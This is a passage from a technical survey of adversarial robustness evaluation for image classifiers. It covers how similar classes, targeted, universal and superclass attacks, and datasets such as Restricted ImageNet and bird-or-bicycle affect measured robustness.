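The number of similar classes is a poor guide to how easily an attack transfers. Canine images, which have many similar classes, produced 21.3 adversarial examples each, compared with 15.2 for all images. But bird images also have many similar classes, and they produced only 11.6 each. Beverage images produced 30.7 each, although ImageNet has only four beverage classes. The beverage figure comes from just 40 images.

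Removing all the canine images would only slightly lower the average number of examples per image, from 15.2 to 14.3, and the transfer rate, from 18.1% to 17.0%.

The definition of success affects the rate more. If we still counted every attempt but stopped counting a change from one canine to another as a success, the rate would be 15.3%. If we excluded every label in the original top five, it would be about 5.2%.

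Whether to exclude such changes depends on the purpose of the test. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of them plausible misclassifications and doubt that mistaking one breed of brown dog for another matters as much as misreading a road sign. But a small change to the pixels still altered the network's answer, and someone who relies on that answer may need to know the breed. Excluding the whole top five would also discard harmful mistakes, since the second-ranked label can be far in meaning from the first.

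### The large budget and the filtered images

The PGD budget of 38/255 is more than nine times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues chose a large budget to obtain many transfers, but the attacks usually needed less than all of it. For the pairs of networks in the earlier study's detailed tables, the average PGD change was between 0.06 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 15/255 to 20/255.

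Changes this large can alter a label even without an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to the same 19,025 images, or changed their contrast, within the same ℓ∞ limit, and at least one network changed its label for 9,615 of them, about half. Some of the adversarial examples may therefore have transferred more because of the size of the change than because of its direction. Fewer attacks would transfer at 4/255, and those that did would probably involve images with other high-scoring classes, so the top-five share might be higher.

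The selection of images could also bias the result. The study excluded any image that at least one of the seven networks misclassified. Based on 50 validation images per class, this kept about 66% of the bird images but only 38% of the canine ones. Some network had presumably already mistaken many of the excluded dogs for another breed, and such images are the easiest to push into a similar class. The study may therefore understate how often attacks on the full validation set would cause dogs to be classified as other breeds.

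### How different attacks move the label

In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020), Mopuri, Shaj and Babu directly attacked four undefended networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and compared how far different attacks moved the label. They used 10,000 correctly labelled validation images. The ℓ∞ budget was 10 on the 0–255 scale, except for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for small changes without a fixed limit.

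Their measure of semantic confusion uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares two concepts by their positions in WordNet:

similarity(a, b) = 2 · depth(nearest shared ancestor) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

If two dog breeds are both at level 12 and share an ancestor at level 11, their similarity is 22/24, or about 0.92. If a truck is at level 10 and shares only a level-3 ancestor with one of the breeds, their similarity is 6/22, or about 0.27. Mopuri and colleagues count a changed label as semantic confusion if its similarity to the original label is below 0.7, and then average over all the images.

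Visual confusion is defined the same way, but the similarity comes from the network. Its last layer has a vector of weights for each class, and two classes count as visually similar if the cosine similarity between their vectors is at least 0.1. About 95% of class pairs fall below each of the two thresholds.

An image that keeps its label adds zero to both averages, so they depend on how often an attack succeeds as well as how far it moves the label. An attack that rarely succeeds but always moves labels to distant classes when it does could therefore get the same score as one that often succeeds but seldom reaches distant classes.

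A third measure is how far the original label falls in the network's ranking. DeepFool almost always just swapped the first and second labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. The version of Carlini-Wagner tested behaved similarly. PGD pushed the original label much further down. On a summary scale where 0 means the original label never loses first place and 1 means it always falls out of the top 100, PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on the four networks, and DeepFool scored 0.02 on each.

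DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also caused the least semantic confusion. Among the attacks that compute a separate change for each image, an iterative attack aimed at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability caused the most. PGD and FGSM caused more than DeepFool, even though neither targets a particular class.

This fits the fact that some attacks stop at the first class boundary while others keep raising the loss. The 71.1% that Ozbulak and colleagues found comes from the smallest successful changes, so the share may differ for other attacks on ImageNet.

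When Mopuri and colleagues attacked 800 images from 117 dog classes on GoogLeNet, the attacks tailored to each image often changed the label to another dog class. For PGD they mention a figure above 85%, apparently the share of these images that became another dog. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over all other classes, that share would be 11.6%. The result is close to the 84.6% that Ozbulak and colleagues found for canines, even though the attacks differed.

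The ranking of the networks depended on the measure. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion and usually kept the original label nearest the top, but it had the most visual confusion. The comparison of visual confusion is doubtful because each network's visual similarities come from its own weights.

### When appearance and meaning disagree

Some attacked images were assigned to classes that look like the correct one but are far from it in meaning. In an example from Mopuri and colleagues, DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, both of which have a bumpy, rounded surface. Their semantic similarity was only 0.46, well below the threshold of 0.7, but their visual similarity was 0.23, more than twice the threshold for that measure. GoogLeNet had already ranked the wrong label second before the attack.

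An object's surroundings can also link its class to another. GoogLeNet mistook an attacked image of a yurt for an alp, perhaps because pictures of both often contain sky and open land, though a yurt's outline also somewhat resembles a mountain's. It mistook eggnog for a mixing bowl, and nearly all the eggnog pictures include a bowl or something like one. The visual similarity was 0.137 for yurt and alp, and 0.25 for eggnog and mixing bowl.

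These are chosen examples, and Mopuri and colleagues say that such cases are uncommon, since the labels a network ranks highest are generally similar in both ways. The examples still help to explain why attacked images of mechanisms mostly landed in the top five but almost never on another mechanism. A network learns its classes from pictures, and ordinary training doesn't use the WordNet hierarchy.

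The visual measure shows which classes a network treats alike, but a person might judge their appearance differently. The four networks mostly agreed on how similar each pair of classes was, with an average variance of 0.0006. But that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.024, a quarter of the threshold, so a borderline pair could count as similar in one network and dissimilar in another.

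### One perturbation for many images

Every attack so far that kept images near their original class computed a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through 10,000 training images in turn. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would push the image over a class boundary, added it to the pattern and cut the result back to the size limit.

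With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the finished patterns changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the validation images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each one nearly all the arrows led to a single label, which the method had not selected in advance. The researchers call these dominant labels and suggest that they occupy large regions of image space.

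The graph confirms that a universal perturbation can send many different classes to the same label, but the paper does not report what share of images went to each label. Mopuri and colleagues give a rough figure: after a universal perturbation, GoogLeNet's labels for all 50,000 validation images covered only 17% of the classes, or about 170. Universal perturbations also caused more semantic confusion than the image-specific attacks on all four networks.

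A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Adding a fixed pattern to a picture changes each class's score by an amount that is the same for every picture. Suppose a pattern raises the score for "wool" by 8 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Every picture whose highest score is less than 8 points above its "wool" score is then classified as "wool", whether it shows a terrier or a bridge. A similar breed may be only one point behind the terrier's true label, but the pattern doesn't raise that breed's score. In a real network, a pattern's effect varies with the picture and several classes gain at once, so the runner-up can still win if it started far enough ahead of the other wrong classes.

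That may be why the old links between classes do not disappear entirely. Mopuri and colleagues found that universal perturbations still caused some dogs to be classified as other kinds of dog. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the 2016 experiment on the much smaller PASCAL VOC dataset and found a few dominant labels, along with strong links within groups, such as between cat and dog.

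Universal perturbations therefore show that an attack need not favour similar classes, even when it is designed without regard to which wrong label it produces. Other attacks are designed to avoid similar classes.

### Later networks

Universal perturbations also work on newer designs. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) computed patterns with a budget of 10/255 that changed the predicted label of 96.2% of validation images on ResNet-50 and 85.6% on DeiT-B, a vision transformer. Patterns computed on one network transferred poorly to transformers, with a success rate of at most 36.8%.

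The method of Ye and colleagues also suggests why some labels dominate. It looks for a pattern that turns each image's features, in the layer just before the class scores, away from their original direction. Ye and colleagues found that the attacked images' features then gathered around one new direction. The network computes its class scores from these features, so images with nearly the same features tend to receive the same label.

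In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) extended universal perturbations to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with text. These models can classify a picture by comparing it with each class name. A single pattern with a budget of 12/255 worked across different datasets, CLIP models and tasks. They mainly measured the success rate, which does not show whether the wrong answers were close to the right one.

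Nobody seems to have repeated Ozbulak and colleagues' group-by-group count on models from 2025 or 2026. In their results, the two transformers had a lower top-five share than the older networks, but not a lower share of attacked canine images still classified as canines. That share was 85.7% for ViT-Base and 88.4% for ViT-Large, compared with 81.7% for AlexNet.

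## Attacks that must reach a dissimilar class

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues built an attack that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, because they had little interest in errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Other researchers later tested ImageNet defences using randomly chosen wrong labels as targets, for much the same reason. Another group let the attack produce any label but counted it as a success only if that label was outside the true label's superclass. How robust a network appears depends heavily on which of these rules the tester uses.

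### The least-likely class method

The untargeted attack that Kurakin and colleagues used for comparison, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random starting point. For the targeted attack, they look up y_LL, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image, and keep it as the target throughout. In the PGD formula, y_LL then replaces the true label y, and a minus sign replaces the plus:

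xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y_LL)) ]

In a well-trained network, the least likely label is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack targeting it might make the network label a dog as an airplane. Both attacks took steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale, with 20 steps at a budget of 16 and fewer at smaller budgets.

The table shows the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3, before and after each attack. Each pair of figures comes from a separate random sample of about 102 images.

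| Budget (0–255 scale) | Basic iterative method | Least-likely class method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.5% → 28.4% | 75.5% → 20.6% |
| 4 | 74.5% → 12.7% | 80.4% → 9.8% |
| 8 | 73.5% → 26.5% | 78.4% → 0.0% |
| 16 | 81.4% → 28.4% | 79.4% → 1.0% |

At budgets of 8 and 16, the targeted attack caused far more errors than the basic untargeted method, even though it has the harder task. Any change within the budget that makes the network choose the least likely label is also a successful untargeted attack, so a perfect untargeted attack could never do worse than a targeted one. The basic method must therefore have missed many changes that would have worked. One possible reason is that its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, a problem that also weakens PGD, while the gradient toward an improbable label stays large. The figures include every wrong label, so they don't show how many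 images were classified as the least likely one.

Attacks that pushed images toward a distant class were also easier to undo. Kurakin and colleagues printed their attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. At a budget of 16, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 72.2% of the images that the least-likely class method had broken, compared with 40.4% for the basic method and 12.5% for FGSM.

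### Random targets in tests of defences

By 2018, some researchers were using dissimilar target classes to test defences as well as to make more interesting attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported only targeted results on ImageNet. They cited advice from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can confuse two very similar dog breeds, which makes accuracy under those attacks less meaningful. They targeted either a random class or the least likely one.

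Their defence, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give an image and its attacked copy similar class scores. They reported 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. None of their attacks took more than ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps. They made it predict the randomly chosen target class for 98.6% of the images, and it classified 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, it classified 0.1% correctly. The defence failed against both kinds of attack, so the original test was probably weak because it used too few steps rather than because of its choice of targets. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released.

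The re-evaluation's more lasting argument is that success in a targeted test is stronger evidence for an attack than for a defence. Producing a chosen label is harder than producing just some wrong label, but resisting one randomly chosen label is easier than resisting all 999. Engstrom and colleagues say the original advice, which Athalye helped write, was about evaluating attacks and was never a way to show that a defence is secure. They also object to Kannan and colleagues' training on targeted attacks, because the attacker in the min-max problem then no longer looks for the change that most increases the loss.

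### One network, two very different scores

The two kinds of score can be far apart, as they are for the network that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. The network has extra blocks that smooth out noise in its internal features. They trained it on targeted attacks and, following what they called common protocol for ImageNet, tested it with targets drawn uniformly at random. At a budget of 16, it classified 55.7% of images correctly under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000 steps.

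Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retested the published network at 16/255 and found an untargeted accuracy of 7.5%. The drop from 42.6% may come partly from their use of a different loss and only the first 1,000 test images. Their random-target attack on the same images reached its target only 38.0% of the time, so counting every missed target as a success for the defence would give a robustness of 62%.

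The table gives their results for three defences on ImageNet. Their own method, local linearity regularization, trains the network so that its loss changes almost linearly around each image.

| Defence | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
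| Local linearity regularization | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearity regularization | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, the budget that RobustBench uses, all three defences look almost perfect against random targets, which hides a difference of more than seven points between them. Even a 0.4% success rate against random targets implies that the average image has about four wrong classes within the attack's reach, because there are 999 wrong classes in total. This estimate is rough because it rests on four successful attacks, but it shows how an attack with a random target can fail nearly every time on images that an untargeted attack breaks easily.

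At 16/255, the untargeted scores are so low that they barely separate the defences. Qin and colleagues suspect the budget is too large, because some of the attacked images seemed to contain parts of other objects. Training on targeted attacks is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since their own method doesn't use targets and scored no better.

The gap also appears on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes for each image. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that one defended network had 73.05% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the least likely class as the target, 70.11% with a random target, and 53.02% without a target. All three figures are the share of images labeled correctly, so they are easier to compare than the two columns for ImageNet. Random targets lowered accuracy slightly more than the least likely class did,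 probably because a random draw sometimes picks a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat.

### The superclass attack

An attacker given a random target must reach that particular class, even when many other dissimilar classes would do just as much harm. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) removed this restriction by defining a hierarchical adversarial example as one whose wrong label belongs to a different superclass from the true label. Under this definition, an attack on an image of a Persian cat fails if it produces the label "Siamese cat" but succeeds with any non-cat label.

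Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, compared 20 ways of finding such examples, 19 of them new. Write S(y) for the set of classes in the superclass of the true label y. An altered image x* counts as a success if

f(x*) ∉ S(y) and d(x, x*) ≤ ε

where f(x*) is the label the network gives and d measures the size of the change. If every superclass contains a single class, this is the ordinary definition of an adversarial example. Superclass accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is still in the right superclass.

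Five of the methods run one targeted attack after another, each aimed at a different class outside the superclass, until one succeeds. The 2021 method doesn't specify an order, so Kumano and colleagues assumed it follows the class numbering. Their own four versions start with the outside class with the highest score on the unaltered image, and can stop after k classes to save time.

The other 15 methods run a single attack that tries to push down the whole superclass at once. Pushing down only the true class wouldn't be enough, because a Persian cat could simply become a Siamese. The methods differ in how they combine the classes:

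- Max-based methods push down whichever class in the superclass currently scores highest. This can cause oscillation, where pushing down "Persian cat" raises "Siamese cat", and pushing that down raises "Persian cat" again.
- Sum-based methods add up a quantity for every class in the superclass, such as its score or probability, and push down the total.
- LogSumExp methods also push down every class, but concentrate on those with high scores. If three classes in a superclass score 3, 2 and 0, they receive about 71%, 26% and 4% of the push.

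Many versions also raise the strongest class outside the superclass. The best one over 100 steps multiplies each score z by the class's probability p and maximises

−Σ p_i z_i + p_j z_j  (sum over all classes i in the superclass)

where j is the outside class with the highest score.

The obvious extension of PGD, which adds up the cross-entropy losses of all the classes in the superclass, hardly works. Kumano and colleagues explain that the terms conflict, because each one lowers its own class and raises all the others. In a superclass of n classes, the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the score of class k is n·p_k − 1. With five classes, the attack therefore raises the score of any class that has more than 20% of the probability. If the network gives "Persian cat" a probability of 90%, the first step pushes that probability even higher. After 100 steps, an undefended CIFAR-100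 network still had a superclass accuracy of 77.2%, while the better methods brought it to zero.

### Accuracy, speed and stability

Kumano and colleagues tested an undefended and an adversarially trained network on each of CIFAR-100 and 5,000 ImageNet images. They used PGD with up to 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. Their better methods lowered the superclass accuracy of both undefended networks to 0% in under a minute. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained networks.

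| Attack | CIFAR-100, superclass accuracy | Time | ImageNet, superclass accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Ordinary untargeted PGD | 43.1% | 2 min | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Best sum-based method | 26.3% | 1 min | 21.7% | 2 min |
| Sorted targets, first only | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| Sorted targets, first five | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| Sorted targets, all | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
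| Targets in numerical order, all | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |

Trying every outside class on ImageNet took more than a day for a tenth of the validation set, and broke about one more image in a hundred than a two-minute attack. Kumano and colleagues therefore advise against it as a standard test. That seems reasonable for comparing defences, as long as the faster attack's score is understood to be slightly too high.

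After one step, a LogSumExp version was narrowly the strongest method on both datasets. After 100 steps, the sum-based version in the table was the best of the 15 single-attack methods. The results also fit the oscillation explanation. With the same probability-weighted loss, the max-based method left 30.0% of CIFAR-100 images in the right superclass, and the sum-based method left 26.3%. On ImageNet, where the superclasses are much smaller and leave less room for oscillation, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%.

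Ordinary untargeted attacks can cause superclass misclassification, although Kumano and colleagues claim that they "cannot cause superclass misclassification". In their own results, ordinary PGD achieved about two thirds of the strongest superclass attack's drop in superclass accuracy on the defended CIFAR-100 network, and almost nine tenths on ImageNet. This was partly because they let PGD continue until the label left the superclass. AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, so it would probably move fewer images out of their superclass.

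The ImageNet groups are also a poor test of the problem that motivated the work. The 1,000 classes are divided into 558 groups, an average of 1.79 classes each, so at least 116 classes must be alone in their group. The 120 dog breeds can't all be in one group, because a group of that size would raise the standard deviation of the group sizes to about 5, and Kumano and colleagues report 1.57. Some changes from one breed to another must therefore count as leaving the superclass, which helps to explain why ordinary PGD did so well. CIFAR-100, with 20 groups of five, is a clearer test, though its groups don't always follow appearance either.

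### Whether mistakes between similar classes should count

The argument for ignoring such mistakes is that they do little harm. Kumano and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can safely mistake a Persian cat for a Siamese, but could cause an accident if it mistook the cat for a sign giving a minimum speed of 120 km/h. If most successful attacks only make a network confuse similar classes, a low robust accuracy makes the network look more dangerous than it is. In transfer experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, most attacked images of canines were misclassified as other canines, which suggests that this problem applies to ImageNet.

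The argument for counting label changes between similar classes comes from the definition of robustness. Qin and colleagues define a network as robust at an image if no change within the budget alters its top label. If such a change switches the label from one terrier to another, the network is not robust at that image, even if nobody much minds the mistake. Engstrom and colleagues' point about targets also still applies, because a defence that resists attacks towards distant labels may do nothing against attacks towards similar ones.

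Suppose that changes within the budget can make a network label a picture of a terrier as two other terriers or as a mop, but as nothing else. The picture fails an untargeted test, and would fail it even if the mop label were unreachable. It fails a superclass test only because the mop label is reachable. In a random-target test, only three of the 999 possible targets are reachable, so the attack nearly always fails and the picture looks safe, even though the network can be made to label a dog as a mop.

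A high untargeted score is therefore the most informative result, provided that the attack was strong. It covers serious mistakes as well as trivial ones, because "truck" is also a wrong label for a terrier. A low score doesn't show how serious the mistakes are, so superclass accuracy is useful in that case. A low success rate against random targets establishes much less, since an attacker who wants to cause harm can choose an easier target. A high success rate, however, shows that an attacker can largely dictate the network's answer, which the other two scores cannot show.

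The complaint about dog breeds seems to justify reporting a score under distant targets alongside the untargeted score, but not in place of it. The same network will normally score higher under distant targets, and a reader who doesn't know the targets were restricted could mistake the difference for progress.

A superclass score also depends on how the classes are grouped. Signs for 30 km/h and 120 km/h look alike and would naturally share a superclass, but confusing them could be deadly. Kumano and colleagues hope to group classes by danger in later work. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), whose attack must also choose a label outside the original group, suggests one grouping based on use. It divides 365 kinds of scene into 60 private and 305 non-private ones. Under that division, a mistake counts if it could expose a private photograph, even if the two scenes look alike.

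## Restricted ImageNet and bird-or-bicycle: datasets without similar classes

A researcher can change the dataset so that fewer of its classes are alike, instead of restricting which wrong labels an attack may aim for. Restricted ImageNet merges similar ImageNet classes, such as the dog breeds, into single classes. Bird-or-bicycle has two classes, which people can easily tell apart.

### Restricted ImageNet

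Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made Restricted ImageNet for practical reasons in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Sorting pictures into 1,000 classes is hard even without an attacker. Ordinary training on ImageNet already took a lot of computation, and adversarial training takes more because it also attacks every batch of images.

The paper's text mentions eight groups, but its table lists nine. The table below gives the number of original ImageNet classes in each group.

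| Group | Original classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | 58.1% |
| Bird | 21 | 10.3% |
| Insect | 20 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 18 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 9 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 5 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 5 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 4 | 2.0% |
| Frog | 3 | 1.5% |
| Total | 203 | 100% |

The other 797 classes are left out, including every vehicle and tool and more than half of the birds.

More than half of the pictures in Restricted ImageNet are of dogs, because most of the original ImageNet classes it combines are kinds of dog and each has about the same number of pictures. A program that answered "dog" to everything would be right 58% of the time, and no attack could lower that figure, so a robust accuracy of 60% would mean very little. The dataset also keeps cats and dogs as separate classes, which attacks on CIFAR-10 make networks confuse especially often. But cats are so rare in Restricted ImageNet that a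 network could call every cat a dog and lose only 2.5 points of average accuracy.

Later researchers measured pixel distances between the dataset's classes and used its nine groups to test how people label attacked images.

### Distinct classes can still be hard to defend

Tsipras and colleagues asked whether robust training has to lower clean accuracy. In their experiments, it lowered clean accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and the drop grew with the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 86.54% with a budget of 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255.

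They also proved that such a loss can occur with only two classes that are easy to tell apart. Each input in their example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each of the 10,000 weak features is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature to −0.03y. The sign of the average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

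The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of at least 2η is at most

p · δ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right can get at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% right with or without an attack, as long as the budget is below 1. This artificial example doesn't prove that photographs work this way, but it shows that robustness may still require lower clean accuracy after similar classes are removed.

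### Fewer classes or less similar ones

Restricted ImageNet can't show by itself how much similar classes matter. Tsipras and colleagues didn't train a network on all 1,000 classes for comparison, and they give their Restricted ImageNet accuracies only in graphs. Comparing these accuracies with RobustBench scores wouldn't help much, because Tsipras and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about a third of the 4/255 used by RobustBench.

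The dataset also changes several things at once. Attacks can make the network label the earlier terrier picture as either of two other terrier breeds or as a mop. Merging the breeds removes the two terrier labels, and leaving out household objects removes the mop, so the picture now counts as robust. Only the merging is related to similarity. The merged dog class also has more than 100 times as many training images as a single breed, which probably helps the network.

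A better test would merge the 203 classes into nine groups twice, once by similarity and once at random, keeping the group sizes the same. A difference in robust accuracy would then come from which classes share a label.

The transfer experiments of Ozbulak and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison for canines. Merging all the canine classes would have removed 84.6% of the successful attacks on canine pictures, while merging a random group of the same size would have removed about 12.9%. Most of the benefit of merging the canines would therefore come from their similarity. The real benefit would be smaller than 84.6%, because an attacker who knows which classes are merged can target a class outside the group.

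### Scoring a 1,000-class model by groups

Researchers can also merge classes without retraining, by converting the output of an ordinary ImageNet model. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) did this with 16 groups that cover 207 of the 1,000 classes.

Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark imitates people who disguise forbidden pictures to get them past a website's automatic filters. It has 22 kinds of alteration, such as overlaid icons, colour patterns and changes of artistic style. The alterations can be large and obvious, as long as a person can still tell what the picture shows. People can't reliably tell more than 100 dog breeds apart in such pictures, so classifiers only have to identify the broader group. Stimberg and colleagues adjusted each alteration so that the group was unrecognisable in at most two of 50 sample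 pictures.

To get a probability for each group, they average the model's probabilities for the group's member classes. For a group G with n_G classes, the score is

score(G) = (1/n_G) · Σ p_i  (sum over all classes i in G)

The group with the highest score becomes the answer. Averaging the probabilities follows from Bayes' rule if the model treats its original classes as equally common and the test treats the groups as equally common. Adding them instead would favour dogs, which account for about 110 of the benchmark's 207 classes, judging by their share of almost 53% of its pictures.

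But averaging makes dogs easy to mislabel. Suppose a model gives one terrier class a probability of 90% and a class in a four-member group the remaining 10%. The dog group then scores 0.90/110, or 0.008, and the small group scores 0.10/4, or 0.025, so the small group wrongly wins. An attacker needs only to raise the small group's share to about 3.5%. Averaging the raw class scores instead of the probabilities has the same problem, because one very high terrier score hardly changes an average over 110 breeds. Choosing the group that contains the model's top label, as Kumano and colleagues did for superclass accuracy, avoids it.

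Stimberg and colleagues also give each group equal weight in the final accuracy, so a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score 6.25% instead of almost 53%. They count a picture as correctly classified only if the model names the right group under all three alterations that researchers may not use in training.

Good results on this benchmark are weak evidence of robustness to small pixel changes. Networks trained on the alterations gained no robustness to norm-bounded attacks, and adversarial training at 4/255 made networks worse at recognising the altered pictures.

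### Bird-or-bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) went further and proposed a contest with only two classes and no perturbation budget. Attackers could submit any image, whether they had altered a photograph, rotated it or searched for one that the model got wrong.

The choice of classes matters much more without a perturbation budget. In an ordinary test, the attacked image keeps the label of the original photograph. An image submitted to the contest may have no original, so people have to decide what it shows, and they would often disagree about breeds of terrier. Brown and colleagues wanted a task where people could reliably label any image and existing networks already made no mistakes on ordinary test images. They also wanted it to be too hard for a hand-written program, because the contest was about machine learning.

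The pictures came from OpenImages, a large public collection. At least three paid reviewers answered whether each picture contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. A picture qualified only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it could not be a toy, drawing or sculpture. Attackers' images had to pass the same review.

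A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on every adversarial image, since the aim was to build a model that never makes a confident mistake. It also had to do well on a private set of ordinary pictures, so that it couldn't abstain on everything. The proposal's main text requires 80% accuracy on these pictures, which would permit some wrong answers. The appendix instead requires perfect accuracy on 80% of them, which fits the aim better.

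According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an attacker could break a model with a single image that the reviewers unanimously called a bicycle and the model confidently called a bird. Attackers would have the model's code and weights. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attack, and the other half would go to attackers.

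This rule is much stricter than an accuracy score. A model with 99.9% robust accuracy would be far ahead of every other entry on RobustBench, but one confident error in a thousand would lose this contest.

### What became of the contest

The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and changes pixels within an ℓ∞ limit. The boundary attack searches for a small ℓ2 change by moving along the border between the two classes. The spatial attack tries many rotations and shifts. The contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues), lists the results as accuracy on the 80% of images where the model was most confident.

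| Model | Clean | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on bird-or-bicycle pictures, undefended | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, undefended | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES entry, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended networks in the table almost never confused birds with bicycles on clean pictures, but small pixel changes made them wrong nearly every time. A large difference between two classes therefore gives an undefended network almost no protection, as in the invented example with the cat and the truck.

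The last entry's perfect score is weaker evidence, because a model can beat fixed attacks without becoming robust. Brown and colleagues showed this with a few lines of code that add random noise to the input and round the output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding leaves SPSA no gradient to estimate. They planned the full contest partly to expose such defences.

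It seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers were still checking the December entry and preparing the launch, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the project's code to 17 September 2020, as does Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page, updated in December 2025. So nobody knows whether a model could have survived 90 days of unrestricted attacks, even with just two classes.

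### Adding similar or dissimilar classes to RIVAL-10

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similar classes more directly by adding classes to a dataset. They started with RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Each photograph is also labelled for 18 visual attributes. They then added further ImageNet classes, five or ten at a time. A language model picked these classes to be either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. The researchers measured how close the classes were by the distances between class centres in a network's features.

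They mainly studied the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the attributes in a picture and then predicts a label from them. They compared it with an ordinary network.

An image generator produced every test picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The researchers changed the generator's input rather than the pixels, which are the usual target. In one test, they added random noise of size ε to the vector, which changes the picture smoothly. In the other, they switched a number of randomly chosen attributes on or off. They then counted how often the predicted label changed. The results are averages over random changes, so an attacker searching for the worst case could change the label much more often.

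The next table gives the share of labels that changed for an ordinary DenseNet-161.

| Change | Original 10 classes | With 10 similar classes | With 10 dissimilar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.72% | 0.03% |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 0.00% | 3.39% | 0.10% |
| Noise, ε = 0.3 | 0.09% | 6.68% | 0.12% |
| Noise, ε = 0.5 | 0.10% | 9.07% | 0.18% |
| Noise, ε = 0.8 | 0.16% | 8.51% | 0.29% |
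| 1 attribute switched | 0.02% | 5.50% | 0.15% |
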